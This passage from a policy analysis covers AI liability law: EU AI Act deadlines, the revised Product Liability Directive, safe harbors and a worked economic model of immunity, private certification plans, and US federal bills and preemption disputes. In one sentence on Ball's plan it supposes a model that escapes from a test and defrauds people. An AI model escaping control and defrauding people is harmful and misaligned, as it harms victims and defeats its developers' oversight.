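The Commission first proposed tying the deadline to the standards. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards or other guidance were ready, or twelve months after for AI built into products such as machinery, and by set final dates in any case. This would have guaranteed some time to prepare, but companies would not have had a fixed starting date to plan around.

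The final law uses fixed dates instead. The duties apply from December 2, 2027, for standalone systems and from August 2, 2028, for AI built into products, according to the Data Protection Report (2026). Cooley notes that the EU published the change on July 24, 2026, nine days before the original deadline. By then, companies that had taken the deadline seriously had done most of the work. If the standards are delayed again, the fixed dates will bring back the original problem.

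Other parts of the act already apply, and the EU has added to them. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the 2026 changes include a ban, starting December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. That ban is much easier to follow than a duty to make a system appropriately accurate.

| Law | When its main duties apply | What a company can tell beforehand | What remains open |
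|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Which developers it covers; the reporting deadline | What makes a risk "material" |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | The same, with a 72-hour deadline | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | That it must hire an outside auditor | How good the safeguards must be to pass |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | January 1, 2027, unless a court delays it | The maximum penalty; how to divide liability | When a tool "materially influences" a decision |
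| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | December 2027 and August 2028 | Which uses it lists | What is "appropriate" or "acceptable" |

These laws are clearest about whom they cover and what paperwork is due, and vaguest about how safe a system has to be, which courts have also yet to decide. Because government lawyers will bring most of the cases, companies are unlikely to face anything like the per-scan damages at issue in White Castle, but they may wait many years for a judge to define "material". Congress could still displace the state laws.

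### Who pays for AI harm in Europe

The AI Act doesn't give an injured person compensation. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who had to prove that a company was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, it would also have let courts presume that the breach caused the AI's harmful output.

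In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it formally did so that October. Industry groups and several governments had argued that the AI Act and a new product liability law were enough. The Commission was also trying to cut regulation to help European companies compete. Claims based on fault therefore still fall under the national laws of the 27 member states.

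The new product liability law did pass. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, the date by which member states must have written it into their own law. It replaces rules from 1985 and makes several changes that matter to AI companies:

- Software is a product, including AI systems, unless someone develops and supplies it as free, open-source software outside a business.
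- Victims can claim for medically recognized psychological injury and for the loss of personal data, as well as for physical injury and property damage.
- A maker can be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, or for failing to supply a safety update.
- Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.
- Courts can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity gives the victim "excessive difficulties" and the victim shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

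One word in the directive thus settles whether software is a product, a question American courts have been working through case by case since *Garcia*. If the man with chest pain had lived in France and used a chatbot released after December 9, his widow would not have to persuade a judge on that point. She might still have to argue over whether his injury came from the software or from the information it gave him, because the directive's preamble excludes information as such. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. European judges will have to decide whether to treat a chatbot's advice the same way.

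## Giving firms legal protection for meeting a standard

A company can obey every statute that applies to it and still lose a negligence suit, because courts usually treat obeying a statute as the minimum a careful company would do. A legislature can change this with a safe harbor, a rule that removes or reduces liability for companies that meet a stated standard.

### From evidence of care to preemption

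In most American courts, complying with a regulation is only evidence that a firm took care. If the chatbot that answered the man with chest pain had displayed the emergency number as the agency's rule required, his widow could still sue, and the firm could still lose. These courts treat following industry custom the same way. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey, partly because neither had a working radio to pick up the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the federal appeals judge Learned Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that a whole industry can be careless.

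A presumption of care is somewhat stronger. The court assumes that a complying company was careful unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. This may add little, since a plaintiff already has to prove negligence. Its effect depends largely on what the statute accepts as proof that the company wasn't careful. Texas presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable for a product risk if the product met the mandatory federal safety standard for that risk. An injured person can defeat the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the government.

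A legislature can also leave liability in place but reduce the damages. Since 2021, Connecticut has barred punitive damages in many data-breach suits against companies that follow a recognized security framework, though victims can still recover compensation for their losses.

A full safe harbor defeats a claim entirely. Ohio has offered one since 2018 to companies sued in tort over a data breach. But a company must show that its security program "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework, so the two sides may still argue about what is reasonable. Michigan gave drug makers much firmer protection. From the mid-1990s until 2024, it barred nearly all product liability suits over drugs that federal regulators had approved. Patients in Michigan were therefore largely shut out of the $4.85 billion settlement over the painkiller Vioxx.

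Preemption gives firms the most protection because it removes the state-law claim for every company the federal law covers, whether or not Congress replaces it with a federal standard.

Breaking a statute has a more predictable effect than obeying one. In most states, a violation counts as negligence in itself ("negligence per se") if the legislature wrote the statute to prevent that kind of accident and protect people like the victim. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), Cardozo applied the rule against a man who had died driving a buggy at night without the lights that New York law required. So if the chatbot had failed to display the number, the widow would not need to prove that a careful company would have displayed it, but she would still have to prove that her husband would have called.

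This asymmetry makes sense if a statute sets only a minimum, as Kolstad and colleagues recommend when courts also hold companies liable. It makes less sense when an agency has studied a particular product and decided how safe it needs to be.

### What protection gains when courts make mistakes

*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) makes the economic case for protecting firms that comply. In its model, some firms are safe without extra precautions, while others are unsafe and should take them. After an accident, a court can see whether the firm took precautions but sometimes misjudges whether it needed them. Safe firms therefore lose some cases they should win, and the least profitable of them never enter the market.

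That is a problem only if society gains more from a firm's activity than the firm does, as when a drug is worth more to patients than they pay for it. If firms kept the whole benefit, courts could get the best result by making them pay for all the harm they cause, and a regulator could not improve on it. The model also assumes that the government can't subsidize useful firms instead.

In this example, all amounts are in millions of dollars. Each firm that operates produces a social benefit of 100 and keeps 100 − e, where e is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. A safe firm has a 10 percent chance of an accident whatever it does. An unsafe firm has a 20 percent chance, which falls to 10 percent if it spends 30 on precautions. An accident causes harm of 400, so an unsafe firm's precautions prevent 40 of expected harm, more than they cost. Courts misjudge a firm's type a quarter of the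 time.

An unsafe firm that skips precautions pays damages with a probability of 0.20 × 0.75, or 0.15. The damages that just persuade it to spend 30 are therefore

30 ÷ 0.15 = 200.

A safe firm is right to skip precautions, but it still has a 0.10 chance of an accident and, if one happens, a 0.25 chance of losing in court, for a combined probability of 0.025. With damages of 200, its expected cost is 5, so safe firms that would keep less than 5 stay out, which is about 4 percent of them. If courts award the full harm of 400, the expected cost doubles to 10 and about 9 percent stay out. The higher award doesn't lead to more precautions, because unsafe firms already take them at 200. Under strict liability, damages would have to be 300 to induce precautions, and about 29 percent of safe firms would stay out.

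Now suppose a regulator examines 1,000 potential firms in advance, 250 of them safe, and gives immunity to those it judges safe. It misjudges a fifth of each group, so it clears 200 safe firms and 150 unsafe ones. The rest still face damages of 200.

| | 200 safe firms, correctly cleared | 150 unsafe firms, cleared by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| With courts alone | 192 operate | 106 operate, with precautions |
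| With immunity | All 200 operate | All 150 operate, without precautions |
| Change in net social benefit | Gain of $485 million | Loss of $182 million |

The net gain is $303 million, or about 1 percent of the total benefit from all the firms. A regulator that was wrong more than 40 percent of the time would do more harm than good.

Accidents among the cleared firms rise from about 30 to 50, and the victims can't recover anything from those firms. Some victims would have lost in court anyway because the firm had taken enough care. But 30 of the 50 accidents now happen at unsafe firms that skipped a precaution worth taking. The model adds up benefits and harms but doesn't account for who receives the benefits and who suffers the harms, which a legislator has to consider.

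The result also depends heavily on how bad an accident is. When the harm is 400, even an unsafe firm that takes no precautions does more good than harm, since its expected harm is 80 and its benefit is 100. When the harm is 600, its expected harm is 120, which exceeds the benefit. Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that cleared firms should then get at most a discount on damages. In the example they would owe 40, the highest amount that would not deter any safe firm from operating. The discount is worthwhile only if at least 94 percent of cleared firms are safe, compared with a third when the harm is 400. Only 57 percent are, so the regulator should not protect any of them.

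Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that immunity might suit vaccines and drugs but not airlines, because badly maintained planes do more harm than good. By the same reasoning, it might suit a diagnostic tool that helps patients even when its maker has skipped a useful test. The argument for immunity is weakest for models that could contribute to a catastrophe. Leading developers also don't seem to need much encouragement to enter the market, since they kept releasing models while the law was unsettled, so the small company that sells software to emergency rooms has a better claim to protection.

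### Devices, drugs and vaccines

American law already protects some medical products this way, though Congress and the courts have not chosen them by social benefit. In 1996 a doctor inflated a balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's artery above the maximum pressure on its label. It burst, and Riegel needed emergency surgery. He and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter after a full review, and a 1976 statute bars states from imposing safety requirements on devices that differ from the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that the statute barred the Riegels' tort claims, because a verdict against an approved design would in effect be a state requirement.

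The protection is limited in two ways. Most devices that the FDA reviews reach the market through a quicker process, in which the maker shows that a device is similar to one already on sale, and the Court decided in 1996 that patients can generally sue over those devices. Patients can also sue a company that broke the federal requirements. A drafter of AI legislation could similarly offer more protection to products that have had a deeper review.

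Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected the nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it reach an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of this danger, but a Vermont jury found the warning inadequate. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6–3. The drug statute has no clause like the one for devices, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for FDA permission.

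Two years later the Court held that patients generally can't bring such claims against makers of generic drugs, who must copy the brand-name label. A patient's right to compensation can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand-name drug or the generic. Schwartzstein and Shleifer describe the distinction between *Riegel* and *Wyeth* as resting on "subtle jurisdictional grounds". Under their model, it would rest instead on how the product's benefits compare with the harm it does when its maker is careless.

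After lawsuits drove several vaccine manufacturers out of the market, Congress passed a law in 1986 that requires most people injured by routine vaccines to seek compensation from a federal program before they can sue. They don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The program keeps a table of injuries, and if a listed injury appears within the listed time after a shot, the program presumes the vaccine caused it. A tax on each dose pays for the awards. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the law bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

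*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) reports estimates that about 85 percent of the vaccine program's money reaches victims, compared with roughly half of what defendants pay in tort cases. Part of the difference is probably that tort cases usually involve arguing about fault, which is expensive. But Congress capped the program's awards for death and for pain and suffering at $250,000 in 1986 and had not raised the cap almost forty years later. It would have to exceed $700,000 to be worth as much today.

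A similar fund for AI would be hard to design. Doctors can list the injuries a measles vaccine might cause, and the government can count doses. The harms a general-purpose model might cause, such as giving bad medical advice or helping with a fraud, are too varied to list in the same way. A fund for one kind of product, such as diagnostic software, seems more practical.

### Private bodies that certify developers

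Ball accepts that a developer should pay if its model escapes from a test and defrauds people, but he objects to negligence suits over what customers do with a model. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone, whose providers generally aren't liable for their customers' crimes. He also imagines someone finding a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and argues that nobody would sell the water if the finder were liable for everything the apes did after drinking it.

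Ball's more practical arguments are about the courts. He makes the familiar complaint that juries lack expertise, and he objects that the facts of whichever case came first would shape the standard for everyone. He also argues that plaintiffs would sue the richest defendant. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on Anthropic's model. If a business deployed Manus and it injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it had contributed.

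The point about rich defendants is persuasive. The spring example is less so, because negligence makes a developer pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, not for every misuse. A telephone company also doesn't compose the fraudster's message, whereas a model can. If a criminal with no money uses a carelessly released model to empty a stranger's bank account, and the stranger can't sue the developer, the stranger bears the loss without having agreed to it or been able to make the model safer.

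Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards, and developers could choose whether to join one. The body would audit each member every year. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over misuse by others, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It could still face claims under other statutes. Ball prefers that the commission license several bodies, so that they compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking developers.

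Competition among certifying bodies could also reward the most lenient one. Ball responds that the commission could revoke a negligent body's license, which would end legal protection for every developer it had certified and so give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. He admits that this is a blunt instrument. The commission might be slow to revoke the license of a body that had certified most of the industry, even after a serious accident had shown that it should.

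Ball's plan would also lead to disputes over what counts as "misuse." The widow could probably still sue, since asking a chatbot about chest pain is an ordinary use. But OpenAI already argues that Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT caused his death, and immunity for misuse would give every developer a strong reason to make the same argument.

Ball also offers weaker versions of the immunity. It could stop at $500 million of property damage, or certification could create only a presumption of care. Given what Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model implies about severe accidents, immunity with a limit seems better than full immunity.

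Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organization that promotes such certification. Fathom also argues that a jury may have to decide whether a developer's choice of tests was reasonable ten years earlier, and by then other companies will learn little from the verdict about what to do now. Fathom wants experts to keep the standard of care up to date, but acknowledges that plaintiffs still need to be able to have their claims heard in court.

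California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have turned this idea into law. An early version would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defense against suits over injury and property damage. The bill stalled in committee that year. Its weak point was that developers would choose their own certifier, much as banks chose which agencies rated their mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Checking a certifier's work would guard against lax certification better than approving its plan.

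### The federal bills

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, covers AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use to serve clients. It would shield a developer from lawsuits over the AI's errors if the developer published documents describing the model's design, abilities and limits, and kept them up to date. The professional would remain responsible for using the tool carefully.

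Legal protection in exchange for disclosure gives developers a reason to be candid, which ordinary liability may not do. But disclosing a danger doesn't make a product safe. If a scan-reading tool misses a tumor, the developer is protected, and the doctor relied on the tool reasonably, the patient may have no one to sue.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would instead declare AI systems to be products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. That would settle the question that *Garcia* left to other judges. Developers still would not know from the statute how to design a chatbot, because courts would decide which designs are unreasonable. Congress has passed neither bill.

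The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish reports on new models and report serious incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their safeguards continuously.

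A new official in the Commerce Department would write the minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and license the verifiers. The official could raise the thresholds without going back to Congress, which should help the law keep up with the technology.

The verifiers would assess whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as a level that the model's expected benefits outweigh. Juries in negligence cases answer a similar question. The verifiers would be specialists with access to the developer's records, but their answer would not be much easier to predict than a jury's.

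The FRONTIER Act does not give firms immunity from tort suits for passing an audit. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it preserves generally applicable laws, which should include negligence law.

| Proposal | Who writes the standard | How it stays current | Who bears the loss if it is too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan | Licensed private bodies | The bodies revise it | Victims of misuse, unless the developer behaved very badly |
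| SB 813, early version | Private bodies that the state approves | The bodies revise it | Victims who can't overcome the defense |
| RISE Act | Congress, which requires disclosure but sets no level of safety | Developers update their documents | The client, or the professional |
| AI LEAD Act | Courts, applying broad statutory tests | Case by case | The developer, if it can pay |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department, with private verifiers | New rules, without a new statute | The developer, if victims can prove negligence |

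### The fight over preempting state AI law

A federal moratorium on state AI laws would give developers a different kind of protection, because nobody would write a standard for them to meet. The House voted in May 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on most of these laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That November, House Republican leaders were considering using the annual defense bill to try again, according to Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. That attempt also failed.

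President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The proposed framework would shield developers from lawsuits and preempt state laws on developer liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

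In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement asserting that federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

EPIC's argument is strong as it applies to the policy statement. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and a properly made federal regulation can count as federal law, but an agency's opinion doesn't. In 2006 the FDA announced, in the introduction to a rule on drug labels, that its approvals preempted suits like Levine's. In *Wyeth*, the Supreme Court gave that announcement no weight, partly because the agency had not asked for comments on it. The commission did ask for comments, which avoids that problem but doesn't turn a policy statement into law.

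The executive order has a firmer basis, since a president can tell the Justice Department to sue. But a judge would still have to find that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. The Justice Department's case against Colorado never produced such a ruling on the 2024 act, because the legislature replaced the act first. The threat of a lawsuit may have helped change a state's law without a court finding it invalid. That resembles the settlements that critics of regulation by litigation complain about.

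In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a compromise, a draft of the Great American AI Act that would have blocked states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). LawAI (the Institute for Law and AI) opposed passing the draft as written, but thought a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

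The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is narrower than the moratorium. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It is aimed at the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate the companies that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The Act is better than the moratorium because federal duties would replace the state ones, though developers could no longer learn from three states trying different versions.

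Congress was slow to act on any of this. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The November elections changed the bargaining because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mixture of state laws to survive, though a federal standard could follow. On November 19, Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

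A floor protects the public better than a ceiling if the federal standard is too weak, because a state can respond without waiting for Congress. But developers lose most of the uniformity they want from preemption. Someone also has to decide which law is more protective. If a state demanded faster incident reports than the federal act but easier audits, a developer could reasonably argue that the state law is not more protective. Unless the act names an agency to decide, the courts will have to.

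The president could also veto any bill. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, presents the veto threat as an opening for light regulation. The threat could just as easily result in no statute, because many Democrats want a federal minimum that states can exceed, while the White House wants to preempt state laws. Developers would then enter 2027 with state frontier AI laws in force, negligence suits pending and no federal safe harbor.
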